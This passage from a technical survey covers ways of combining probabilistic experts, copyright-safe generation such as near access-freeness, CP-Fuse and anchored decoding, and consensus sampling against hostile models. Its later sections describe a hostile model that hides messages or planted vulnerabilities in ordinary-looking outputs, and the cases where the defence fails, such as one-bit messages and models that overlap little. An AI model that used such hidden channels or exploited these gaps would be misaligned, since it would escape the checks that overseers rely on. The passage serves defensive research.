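The robot also completed more tasks safely in all three cases. But each row uses a different value of $\beta$, and no single value was best for every kind of error. To choose $\beta$, a developer would need to know roughly what kind of errors the checker makes.

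Taking the highest-scoring answer sometimes works better than sampling. Wang and colleagues combined four small language models to choose among up to 200 candidate answers to school mathematics problems. They first used 200 problems with known answers to fit how much weight each model received in the combination. Taking the highest-scoring answer then beat sampling by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points, regardless of which model wrote the candidates.

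Some of the fitted weights were negative. A negative weight can improve accuracy when an expert tends to assign higher probability to wrong answers, but it turns the expert into an anti-expert, so a low probability from it raises an answer's score instead of vetoing the answer. A developer who fits weights this way would have to keep the safety expert's weight above zero.

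## When does the veto block the wrong things?

A veto can also remove the right answer if an expert mistakenly gives it a probability of zero. Hinton's warning about overconfident experts concerns this kind of mistake. In the same lecture, he adds that vague experts work well because their product can still be sharp. An expert can therefore know very little without doing damage, as long as its probabilities reflect its uncertainty.

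The risk of vetoing the right answer grows with the number of experts. If each of ten experts independently gives the right answer a zero in 2% of cases, at least one of them does so in 18% of cases, and the pool then loses the right answer. Adding experts makes it less likely that they all miss a harm, but more likely that one of them blocks something good.

### A word the classifier has never seen

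The simplest false zero comes from the naive Bayes classifier, which many early spam filters used. For each label, such as "spam" or "legitimate", the classifier multiplies the label's prior probability by the probability of each word given that label. Each word acts as an expert on the label, and the classifier estimates these probabilities by counting.

Suppose a filter has learned from 100 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, and a new message contains the four words below. For simplicity, the example ignores words the message doesn't contain.

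| Word | Share of legitimate emails | Share of spam |
|---|---|---|
| "agenda" | 20/100 | 1/100 |
| "minutes" | 15/100 | 1/100 |
| "colleagues" | 10/100 | 1/100 |
| "Ljubljana" | 0/100 | 1/100 |

The first three words favour "legitimate" by 3,000 to 1. But "Ljubljana" makes the product for "legitimate" zero, so the filter gives spam a probability of 1. The zero arises because none of these 100 legitimate emails mentioned Ljubljana, though others might. If the word had appeared in neither set, both products would be zero and the filter couldn't classify the message.

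The usual repair is to add one to every count. Duin and Tax, in *Classifier Conditional Posterior Probabilities*, use the estimate

$$\frac{n+1}{N+c}$$

to avoid zeros for classes with no training examples in part of the data. Here $n$ is the number of examples of one kind, $N$ is the total and $c$ is the number of kinds. In the spam example a word is either present or absent, so $c$ is 2 and 0/100 becomes 1/102. The message now comes out as legitimate by 231 to 1. The repair also weakens good evidence, because the first three words now favour "legitimate" by only 462 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1.

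Learned probabilities can make a product inaccurate even when none of them is zero. *Multiplication of Learned Probabilities is Dangerous*, a blog post about naive Bayes, explains that small errors in the probabilities build up when they are multiplied. If a classifier has $n$ features and estimates each probability from $m$ examples, the random errors partly cancel, but the error in the product still grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}/m$. This error becomes serious when $n$ exceeds $m^2$, which for 100 examples means more than 10,000 features. If the features aren't independent, the errors can be systematic and cancel less.

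Commenters on the post point out that naive Bayes often works well on text anyway. One notes that a classifier only needs to put each case on the right side of a boundary, so its probabilities can be badly wrong without changing the answer. In a system that samples from the product, wrong probabilities do change the output, because they determine how often each result is drawn.

### Products and sums in practice

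In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) tested several combination rules on handwritten digits from envelopes. They trained four classifiers on 18,468 images and tested them on 2,213 others. One classifier broke each digit into lines, curves and loops, while the others used pixel values or the pattern of each row and column. For every image, each rule combined the four probabilities for each digit and chose the digit with the highest result.

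| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Worst single classifier (structural) | 90.85% |
| Best single classifier (hidden Markov model) | 94.77% |
| Median | 98.19% |
| Sum | 98.05% |
| Majority vote | 97.96% |
| Maximum | 93.93% |
| Minimum | 86.00% |
| Product | 84.69% |

The product failed on about 339 images and the sum on 43. The product and the minimum, the two rules with a veto, did worse than every classifier they combined.

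Kittler and colleagues attribute the product rule's failures to classifiers that give the correct digit a probability of zero. For one image of a 0, three classifiers gave the correct digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, while the hidden Markov model gave it 0.00 and chose 8. The sum rule still chose the correct digit, but a zero from one classifier would rule it out under the product rule. The structural classifier also gave all ten digits a zero when an image matched none of its stored patterns, which left the product rule with no digit to choose. The product rule's failures therefore include rejected images as well as wrong digits, and the published figures don't separate the two.

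A small floor on the probabilities would have let the product classify the image of the 0 correctly. If the hidden Markov model had given 0 a probability of 0.001, the product for 0 would have been about 0.0009. The product for 8 could have been at most about 0.000004, because the other three classifiers gave 8 so little probability. Much of the gap between the product and the sum may therefore come from zeros and near-zeros that a floor could fix, rather than from multiplication itself.

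Kittler and colleagues also explain why sums tolerate errors better. Suppose expert $k$ should give an outcome the probability $p_k$ but gives it $p_k+e_k$. If the errors are small, they multiply the correct product and the correct sum by approximately

$$1+\sum_k\frac{e_k}{p_k}\quad\text{(product)},\qquad 1+\frac{\sum_k e_k}{\sum_k p_k}\quad\text{(sum)}.$$

An error in one expert's probability changes the product by the same percentage as it changes that probability. Suppose four experts should report 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02, but the last one reports 0.01. This halves the product but lowers the sum by only 0.4%. An error of 0.01 in one of the other experts would change the product by about 1%.

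The formula assumes that errors are small compared with the probabilities, so it doesn't cover an exact zero. It also shows that a product is safe only if each expert estimates its low probabilities with good relative accuracy, distinguishing 0.02 from 0.01 as reliably as 0.8 from 0.4. Few training sets contain enough rare cases for an expert to learn to do this.

In a second experiment, Kittler and colleagues checked people's identities from their voice, their profile and the front of their face. They compared error rates at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The error rate was 1.4% for voice alone, 1.4% for the product of all three, and 0.7% for the sum. The test involved only 37 people, so a single false rejection would affect 2.7% of them, and the difference between the two rules is only weak evidence that the sum is more accurate.

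The product can also outperform other ways of combining classifiers. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*, Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) used 2,000 digits from the maps of a Dutch utility company. They described each digit in four ways, trained one classifier on each description, and combined the classifiers. The table gives some of their average error rates.

| Type of classifier | Best single | Mean | Product | Median |
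|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian linear | 5.2% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Fisher linear | 7.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Karhunen–Loève linear, one member at chance | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, one set of features unscaled | 3.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 2.7% |

The third row is the most informative about vetoes. One of its four classifiers was wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing among ten digits, yet the product beat the best single classifier. Van Breukelen and colleagues explain that when classes overlap, a Gaussian classifier's probabilities stay close to the priors, so a bad classifier has little influence. That probably applies here too, since the Karhunen–Loève method also estimates its probabilities with a Gaussian classifier. Nearest-neighbour classifiers classify each digit by the closest training examples, which can produce extreme probabilities. When these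 classifiers were combined, the product and the mean both did much worse than the best member, and only the median helped.

An expert's confidence can therefore matter more than its accuracy. If an expert is usually right but occasionally gives the correct answer zero probability, the product also gives that answer zero, whatever the other experts assign. The other experts can still outweigh one that is usually wrong but vague.

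*Combining multiple classifiers by averaging or by multiplying?* (Tax, Breukelen and colleagues, 2000) compares the two rules. Averaging lacks the product's basis in probability theory, but works very well in practice. Kittler and colleagues had derived the sum as an approximation to the product for cases where the evidence barely changes the prior. Clear images of digits change the prior a lot, so the sum's success on them probably comes from its tolerance of errors.

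Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that averaging and multiplying choose the same outcome when there are only two outcomes and two equally weighted experts. Averaging therefore can't correct a mistaken veto in that case. If one expert gives the right answer a probability of zero and the other gives it 0.99, its average is 0.495 and the wrong answer's is 0.505, so the wrong answer wins under both rules. A third expert at 0.99 raises the right answer's average to 0.66, so it wins under averaging, but its product stays at zero.

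More recent results with language models, such as those of Chan and colleagues, favour multiplication. But their experts were one model given two prompts, and a softmax kept every probability above zero, so false zeros were much less likely than with Kittler and colleagues' four unrelated classifiers.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known example of the effect of a pair of zeros when he was criticising Dempster's rule, a method of combining evidence that here gives the same result as a plain product. In the example, two doctors examine a patient and disagree almost completely.

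| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 49.5% |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 1% |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5% |

Both doctors think a tumour is very unlikely, but the product gives it a probability of one. Each doctor's zero rules out the other's preferred diagnosis, so only the tumour remains. Its value before rescaling is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and dividing by $Z$, which is also 0.0001, gives one. The logarithmic pool and the minimum give the same answer.

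This result is defensible if both doctors really have ruled out the diagnoses to which they gave zero. The patient must then have a tumour, just as the monster must be under the third bed when someone has searched the other two. But the conclusion depends entirely on the zeros being exact. If each doctor had given the other's diagnosis one chance in 10,000, the three products would be almost equal and each diagnosis would get a probability of about a third. No doctor can tell a probability of zero from one in 10,000 by judgement.

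Suppose instead that the first doctor is certain of meningitis and the second is certain of concussion. Every diagnosis then has a zero from at least one doctor, so $Z$ is zero and the normalised product is undefined. Tammet and colleagues point out that software sometimes returns one half when two experts conflict totally over a yes-or-no question, which they describe as a convention and not a result of the rule. A program that adds logarithms has the same problem, because every option scores minus infinity. Many programs break such ties by taking the first option in the list, which could be the harmful one.

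### One faulty or hostile member

A single bad or hostile expert can determine the result of a product or leave it undefined. Kittler and colleagues' structural classifier could block every digit by giving them all zero, because its scores did not have to sum to one. An expert whose probabilities sum to one can't block every outcome, but it can give one outcome a probability of one and so veto all the others. The product then gives that outcome a probability of one too, unless another expert gives it zero, in which case the product is undefined.

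Suppose five honest experts each assign probability 0.001 to a harmful answer and 0.999 to a safe one, while a hostile sixth assigns 1 to the harmful answer and 0 to the safe one. The plain product returns the harmful answer every time, and an equal mixture returns it 17% of the time. Requiring every expert to use a softmax would not help much, because if the hostile expert gave the safe answer $10^{-16}$ instead of 0, the harmful answer's probability would still be 91%. Some other rules can withstand a limited number of hostile experts, but a single one is enough to control a plain product.

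### Mixing in a uniform distribution

A floor under every expert's probabilities prevents exact zeros. If there are $n$ possible outcomes, one can replace expert $k$'s distribution with

$$p'_k(x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_k(x)+\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of a uniform distribution. No probability can then fall below $\lambda/n$. One way to read $\lambda$ is as the chance that the expert knows nothing about the case in hand.

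The uniform part of Hinton's unigauss experts gives them such a floor. Hinton points out that multiplying two of these experts gives a sharper distribution when their Gaussians are close together and a vaguer one with several peaks when they are far apart. The combination therefore behaves like a product when the experts agree and more like a mixture when they conflict.

In the example of the two doctors, mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into each doctor's opinion raises each zero to about 0.003. The plain product then gives meningitis and concussion 48.7% each and the tumour 2.6%, close to the mixture's result. The logarithmic pool gives the tumour 10%.

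Mixing in a uniform distribution also weakens the veto when the expert is right. If the mixture is 1% uniform over 100 outcomes, the expert's probability for any outcome is at least $10^{-4}$. A logarithmic pool of two equally weighted experts takes the square root of that probability, so the veto can reduce an outcome only to about a hundredth of its value. Since $Z$ is at most one, the upper bound $\varepsilon^w/Z$ on the probability of harm is also at least 1%.

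The table shows the effect of different uniform shares with 100 outcomes. Its last column compares two outcomes in a plain product. One expert gives the first outcome only the floor and gives the second nearly all of its probability, while each of the other experts favours the first by nine to one.

| Uniform share | Floor | Smallest factor in an equal-weight pool of two | Other experts needed to overrule the veto |
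|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | impossible |
| 0.01% | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 7 |
| 1% | $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 5 |
| 10% | $10^{-3}$ | 0.03 | 4 |

The last column applies whether the veto is mistaken or justified. With a 1% share, five experts can rescue a good outcome that one expert has wrongly blocked, or let through a harmful outcome that one has rightly blocked.

Suppose one of the 100 outcomes is harmful. Expert A gives it zero probability and spreads its probability evenly over the rest. Expert B gives the harmful outcome 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly. Without smoothing, an equal-weight logarithmic pool never produces the harmful outcome. After 1% smoothing of A alone, the pool produces it 2.9% of the time. If A's zero was an estimate, 2.9% may be a fairer forecast. But if A was a filter that had correctly ruled out a dangerous output, smoothing has introduced a risk of producing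 it.

### Penalties that grow more slowly

Another repair changes the shape of the penalty. Hinton's lecture describes images as satisfying many constraints closely while breaking a few by a lot. With Gaussian experts, one large violation can rule out an otherwise ordinary image. Hinton recommends distributions with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, which penalize a large violation much less.

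| Size of violation | Gaussian factor | Cauchy factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $2\times10^{-22}$ | 0.01 |
| 100 | less than $10^{-2000}$ | 0.0001 |

The table gives the probability density relative to no violation, with violation size in units of each distribution's scale. The two penalties are similar for small violations, but at ten units the Gaussian is effectively a hard veto, while the Cauchy only divides the density by about 100. The Cauchy's weaker penalty is useful if large violations are usually harmless exceptions. A Gaussian may be better for a safety rule, because the worst violations are the most important to block.

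The designers of MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, had to soften a rule for a similar reason. MYCIN scored evidence for and against a diagnosis from zero to one. It combined supporting scores $x$ and $y$ as $x+y-xy$, so total support could not exceed one, but it subtracted an objection in full. Tammet and colleagues recount that one moderate objection could therefore cancel any number of confirmations. For example, ten pieces of evidence scoring 0.5 gave total support of 0.999, and a single objection of 0.7 reduced this to 0.299. A later version divided the difference between support and objection by one minus the smaller of the two, which gives 0.997 here. The objection now has almost no effect, which is just as unsatisfactory if the objection was correct.

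### Lowering the exponent of an uninformed expert

A floor treats every case alike, although an expert may be reliable on some inputs and lost on others. Cao and Fleet's generalised product of experts lets each expert's exponent depend on the input $s$:

$$p(x\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\prod_k p_k(x\mid s)^{a_k(s)}$$

An exponent of one gives the expert its full veto, and an exponent of zero removes the expert. Cao and Fleet used these exponents with Gaussian processes, whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. They set each exponent by how much the training data had reduced the expert's entropy at that input, so an expert got an exponent of zero where the data had not reduced its entropy.

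A plain product of Gaussians gets sharper with every added expert, even if none of them has any information about the input. Raising the experts to exponents that sum to one corrects this. If all the experts have the same standard deviation, the product has that standard deviation too.

Variable exponents work less well against false zeros. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even an exponent of 0.01 doesn't soften a hard veto. And an expert that is confidently wrong has low entropy, so a rule based on entropy gives it a high exponent. The method protects the pool from uninformed experts with high entropy, but these are less dangerous than confidently wrong ones.

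Lowering an expert's exponent when it is uncertain can also disable a veto that is needed. An exponent of 0.1 turns a factor of 0.0001 into about 0.4. If a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form, the safety expert may become uncertain and lose most of its influence on a request it was meant to block. CoGATE's confidence check had a similar effect on one code model, where it excluded a security expert that was often right.

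### Calibrating the experts first

The most direct fix is to correct the probabilities before multiplying them. Duin argues in *The Combining Classifier* that fixed rules such as the sum and the product are almost always suboptimal, and that developers can often use their training data to calibrate each classifier's outputs. They can also train another model on those outputs. Duin cautions that the value of either step depends on the circumstances. When van Breukelen and colleagues trained such a model on the outputs of their Gaussian classifiers, its error rate was 5.1%, compared with 1.9% for the plain product.

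Tammet and colleagues show that if an expert's log-odds are too extreme by a factor of $k$, an exponent of $1/k$ corrects them exactly. Each expert can have its own exponent. For example, if an expert's log-odds are always twice what its evidence justifies, an exponent of one half changes a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01. This correction also needs a floor, because an expert that assigns a probability of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, and half of that is still minus infinity.

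Calibration strengthens the pool only as far as the data allow. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 cases, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to $10^{-4}$ takes about 30,000 cases without the outcome. A cautious developer with only 1,000 cases might therefore raise every probability below 0.003 to 0.003. An expert in an equal-weight pool of two could then scale an outcome down to no less than about a twentieth, even if it had been right to give the outcome a far lower probability.

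The calibration data also have to resemble the cases the system will handle. An expert whose low probabilities were accurate on ordinary requests may be wrong about requests designed to mislead it. Both errors then become more common, because an attacker can search for harmful outputs that the expert accepts and harmless ones that it blocks.

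## Can overlap and abstention turn the veto into a guarantee?

A soft veto fails when the experts overlap too little, because rescaling then divides a harmful output's near-zero value by an equally small $Z$. Developers can make the veto more dependable by training the experts so that at least one of them gives each harmful output an extremely low probability, while they still agree on most other outputs. The system can also abstain when $Z$ is tiny, returning no answer instead of the best one available.

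The first of these ideas came from work on copyright. A model that was not trained on a book is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it by chance, so it is easy to obtain a model that assigns the page a near-zero probability.

### Two models that have seen different works

Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. The chance that the model that never saw a given work reproduces a passage from it by accident shrinks exponentially with the passage's length. Every work therefore has an expert that all but excludes it, and the developer doesn't need to build a detector for copied text. The developer must remove duplicates first, because a work in both halves would have no such expert.

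Their standard for the combined model is called near access-freeness. Write $\text{safe}_C$ for the model that has not seen work $C$. A combined model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$,

$$\Delta\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\le k,$$

where $\Delta$ is a measure of divergence in bits. The strictest measure is the largest log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output. With that measure, the definition implies

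$$p(V\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(V\mid x)$$

for any set of outputs $V$, such as all texts substantially similar to $C$. Each extra bit doubles the limit. The standard is relative, so it allows a model to repeat a passage that the user has pasted into the prompt, because the safe model would repeat it too.

Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on $k$ for two ways of combining the models $q_1$ and $q_2$.

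| Combination | Overlap $Z$ | Divergence | Limit on $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled minimum | $\sum_y \min(q_1(y),q_2(y))$ | Largest log-ratio | $\log_2(1/Z)$ |
| Rescaled geometric mean | $\sum_y \sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}$ | Kullback–Leibler | $2\log_2(1/Z)$ |

The first limit is the earlier $\varepsilon/Z$ limit for the rescaled minimum, written in bits. For the geometric mean, the divergences from the two models add up to exactly $2\log_2(1/Z)$, so neither can exceed that. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average of the log-ratio, so it limits the chance of copying only if we also assume that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average.

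In their example, each model has memorised one work and reproduces it half the time. The rest of the time, both models sample from the same distribution of original text.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum or geometric mean | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Original text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each model copies half the time, and so would their average, but the combined model never copies. $Z$ is one half, so rescaling doubles the probability of each original text, and $k$ is one bit.

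The two rules give different results if the probabilities are near zero rather than exactly zero. Suppose each model gives the work missing from its training data probability $10^{-9}$. The minimum then produces each work with probability about $2\times10^{-9}$. The geometric mean produces it with probability about $4.5\times10^{-5}$, because the weight of one half takes the square root of the $10^{-9}$.

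Vyas and colleagues applied both rules token by token to pairs of small language models. Combining the models did not reduce quality. At 350 million parameters, the loss was 3.2 for the original models, 3.16 for the minimum and 3.13 for the geometric mean. The limit on $k$ for the minimum averaged 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the entropy.

These limits add up over a text. At 0.228 bits per token, a 500-token passage could be $2^{114}$ times as likely as under the safe model. This may be acceptable for exact copying, because at about 3.2 bits of entropy per token, a particular passage of that length would have a probability of around $2^{-1600}$ under the safe model. The same limit would be useless against a harm that the safe model produces once in a million answers, however long they are. Copyright is an unusually favourable case because the safe model's probability keeps falling as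 the copied passage gets longer.

Vyas and colleagues also propose a method that rejects outputs instead of rescaling probabilities. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data, and accepts it only if that model's probability is at most $2^k$ times the probability under each model trained on half the data. They tested this on an image generator that had memorised two pictures, which made up about 2% of its training data. With $k = 500$, the method rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. But the method keeps drawing until an output passes, so it would never stop if no output could pass for both half-data models.

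### Keeping the limit over a whole text

Applying the geometric mean token by token has the weakness described earlier for token-level products. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* that models combined this way still copied long passages. Once a text starts to follow a work that one model has memorised, that model puts nearly all its probability on the work's next token at each step and can outweigh the other model.

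Their method, CP-Fuse, adjusts the two models' weights as the text grows, giving less weight to the model that has given the text so far a higher probability. They prove that, whenever the two probabilities differ, either the models' log-probabilities for the text are equal on average after the next token, or CP-Fuse draws that token only from the model that gave the lower probability. A passage that only one model has memorised therefore becomes hard to continue.

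To test this, Abad and colleagues made 7-billion-parameter models memorise their training data by training each one for 50 passes through 3,000 examples. They then gave the models the start of an example and measured the longest exact match between the output and the original. The table gives the average length of these matches, in characters, for the worst 5% of cases on one half of the data.

| System | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
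|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised this half | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Token-by-token geometric mean | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model that never saw this half | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse made the matches 21 to 48 times shorter, close to the length of those from a model that had never seen the examples. The text stayed about as useful. On one set of programming problems, CP-Fuse passed the tests 47% of the time, compared with 42% and 43% for the original models, and its stories got the same fluency score as theirs.

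The test guaranteed that no example was in both halves. A real collection of web text would contain quotations, reviews and unofficial copies of popular works, and CP-Fuse can't suppress a passage that both models have memorised.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting the data by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It combines this model with a much larger, riskier one and sets a budget for how far the whole text may diverge from the safe model. At each token, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models, with weights chosen to keep the divergence within the available budget. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the unused part carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorised, the method starts with a smaller budget.

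They paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, their method's best score for factual accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.20 for CP-Fuse and 0.09 for the safe model alone. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it was designed for two equally capable models. Their method was only about 1.1 times slower than the large model alone.

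The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its guarantee again holds only on average. Suppose the budget for a text is 200 bits, and the safe model would write a certain passage with probability $2^{-1000}$. The budget alone would allow the combined model to write that passage about 20% of the time, as long as it otherwise stayed close to the safe model. He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the largest log-ratio, and this limit rules out such a case. That version's text was more fluent but less accurate.

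### A model can meet the definition and still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying, even when the developer has separated the data perfectly. Each of its two proofs constructs a training method that exploits a gap in the definition.

The first uses a prompt that describes a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The training method stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. Given that description, the model that has seen the work returns it with a probability of one, so every other output has a probability of zero. The other model has no entry for the work and writes something ordinary. As long as this model gives the work a probability above zero, the work is the only output left after rescaling, and the combined model returns it every time.

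This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's limit on $k$ depends on the prompt. Here $Z$ is the second model's tiny probability for the work, so the limit is too large to be useful. The cause is the same as in the earlier examples where the experts had no acceptable alternative to harm. A system that abstained when $Z$ was very small would not return the work.

The second proof works even if $k$ is small and the same for every prompt. The definition covers one answer at a time, and each answer can reveal up to $k$ bits about the training data. For example, suppose the safe model answers a prompt by flipping a fair coin, and the combined model gives heads 52% of the time if a certain bit of the data is 1. Neither answer is more than 1.04 times as likely as it is under the safe model, so $k$ is less than 0.06. But after 10,000 flips the user can expect about 5,200 heads instead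 of 5,000, a difference of four standard deviations, which is enough to reveal the bit. Cohen proves that a user can recover an entire dataset this way with more than 99% probability, using a number of prompts that grows only polynomially with the dataset's length and with $1/k$.

Nobody would train a model like either of these on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. But earlier experiments by other researchers suggest that persistent prompting can make an image generator with this kind of protection produce copies, although the experiments used a modified version of the method.

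Cohen's alternative compares everything a user does with a model to what would have happened if the model had never been trained on the work. If the user would have been very unlikely to copy the work in that case, the real chance of copying must also be low. Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single training example, meets this standard when no copyrighted work contributes to more than one example. The chance of copying is then at most about

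$$e^{\varepsilon}\beta N,$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the user would have copied without access, $N$ is the number of copyrighted works behind the training data, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much one example can affect the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 and there are 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires $\beta$ to be about three in a billion. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest for this reason. A guarantee that covers many prompts is possible, but it is much more demanding than one that covers a single answer.

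### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the copyright method to models that may be hostile. It addresses harms that nobody can detect by looking at the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a vulnerability planted in a long program. A model that hides a message gives its output a much higher probability than an honest model would, so comparing the models' probabilities can reveal that a harmless-looking output is suspect.

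The minimum is a poor rule for this purpose, because one hostile model could block everything by giving zero to every output that the others might produce. Consensus sampling instead averages the smallest few probabilities. Suppose there are $n$ models, and the developer believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also chooses a maximum number of rounds, $R$. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

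1. It picks one of the $n$ models at random and draws an output $y$ from it, which is the same as drawing from an equal mixture.
2. It computes the probability of $y$ under every model.
3. It accepts and returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } n \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

If it has not accepted anything after $R$ rounds, it abstains.

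The following example has three models, of which two are safe. The third always returns a harmful output.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Safe answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Harmful output | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.333 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0003% |

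The algorithm draws the harmful output in a third of rounds but almost never accepts it. Each round has a 40% chance of producing an answer, so the chance of abstaining is 60% after one round and 0.6% after ten.

#### Why the risk limit does not depend on overlap

The proof is short. The chance of drawing $y$ in a given round is the average of all its probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels the denominator, so a round returns $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. Over $R$ rounds, the chance of returning $y$ is at most $R$ times that average.

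Now let $U$ be any set of harmful outputs. For each output, the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular $s$ models, including the $s$ models with the lowest risk. Adding up over $U$ gives

$$P(U)\;\le\;R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in\text{safest } s}p_i(U).$$

The chance of harm is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. In the example, that is at most ten in a million after ten rounds. The limit holds for every set $U$, so nobody has to define harm in advance or know which models are safe.

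This limit has $R$ where the earlier ones had $1/Z$, which matters when the models hardly overlap. Consensus sampling then abstains instead of reassigning the missing probability to harmful output. In the earlier example, where two experts each accepted one safe answer but not the same one, the rescaled minimum returned harm more than 99% of the time. Consensus sampling with $s=1$ and ten rounds would return harm about 1% of the time and otherwise abstain.

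#### How often it abstains

The chance of an answer in any one round, again called $Z$, is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs. The chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is exactly $(1-Z)^R$. A hostile model can lower $Z$ by giving zero probability to everything the safe models favour, but it can't reduce $Z$ to zero if most of the models are safe and overlap.

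With three models, two of them safe, only the third can give an output a lower probability than both safe models do. The second-smallest of the three probabilities is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the two safe ones. If the safe models overlap by 0.2, those smaller values add up to 0.2 over all outputs. The averages of the two smallest probabilities then add up to at least half of that, so $Z$ is at least 0.1 and the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$. That is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. But with 44 rounds, the limit on risk is also 44 times the safe models' average risk.

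Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often than this method must have a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

### A test with hidden numbers

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures as a series of tokens. They used 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three sources. Two were the ordinary model. The third used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in the picture, and the picture still looked normal. They set $s$ to 2. The last column gives the abstention rate the formula predicts.

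| Method | Returned a hidden number | Abstained | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| 2 rounds | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 rounds | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% | 6% |

Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, and the set-up made success almost certain. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. For each prompt, the hostile source put all its probability on one picture. The safe model gives any particular picture a minute probability, so the two smallest values for the hostile picture were both minute and the algorithm had practically no chance of accepting it. An ordinary picture has the same probability $p$ under both safe sources and zero under the hostile one, so its two smallest values average $p/2$. $Z$ is therefore one half, and abstention should halve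 with each round, as it roughly did.

The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed on real image probabilities. It doesn't measure how much independently trained models overlap, or what a more careful attacker could do. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The mixture's 33% is expected because one source in three was hostile.

A second experiment used random 64-bit strings, in which the hostile source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages but not one-bit messages, because a random string from an honest source contains the right bit half the time. A limit of $R$ times the safe models' risk is useful only if that risk is very small.

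### What the guarantee depends on

#### Enough overlap

Two good models can word the same answer in so many ways that they may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose the token-level $Z$ for the geometric mean of two safe models is 0.98 at every step, which means they agree closely. The $Z$ for a 500-token text is then $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004. The models' overlap, which is the minimum's $Z$, is no higher than that. If a hostile third model assigns zero probability to everything they might write, the algorithm needs about 34,000 rounds to answer half the time. The limit on risk is then 34,000 times the safe models' average.

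The real figure may be better or worse. Kalai and colleagues point out that models often adapt to the preceding text. For example, two models may have different punctuation habits, but both tend to continue the style already in use. Even so, they report that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap on long texts between models trained in the same way.

The algorithm is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest designing the models to overlap. For instance, several large models could each write a short hint, and one small trusted model could use the hints to write the answer. They have not tested this. The algorithm also reduces quality, since it cannot distinguish an excellent answer that only one model would give from a hostile one.

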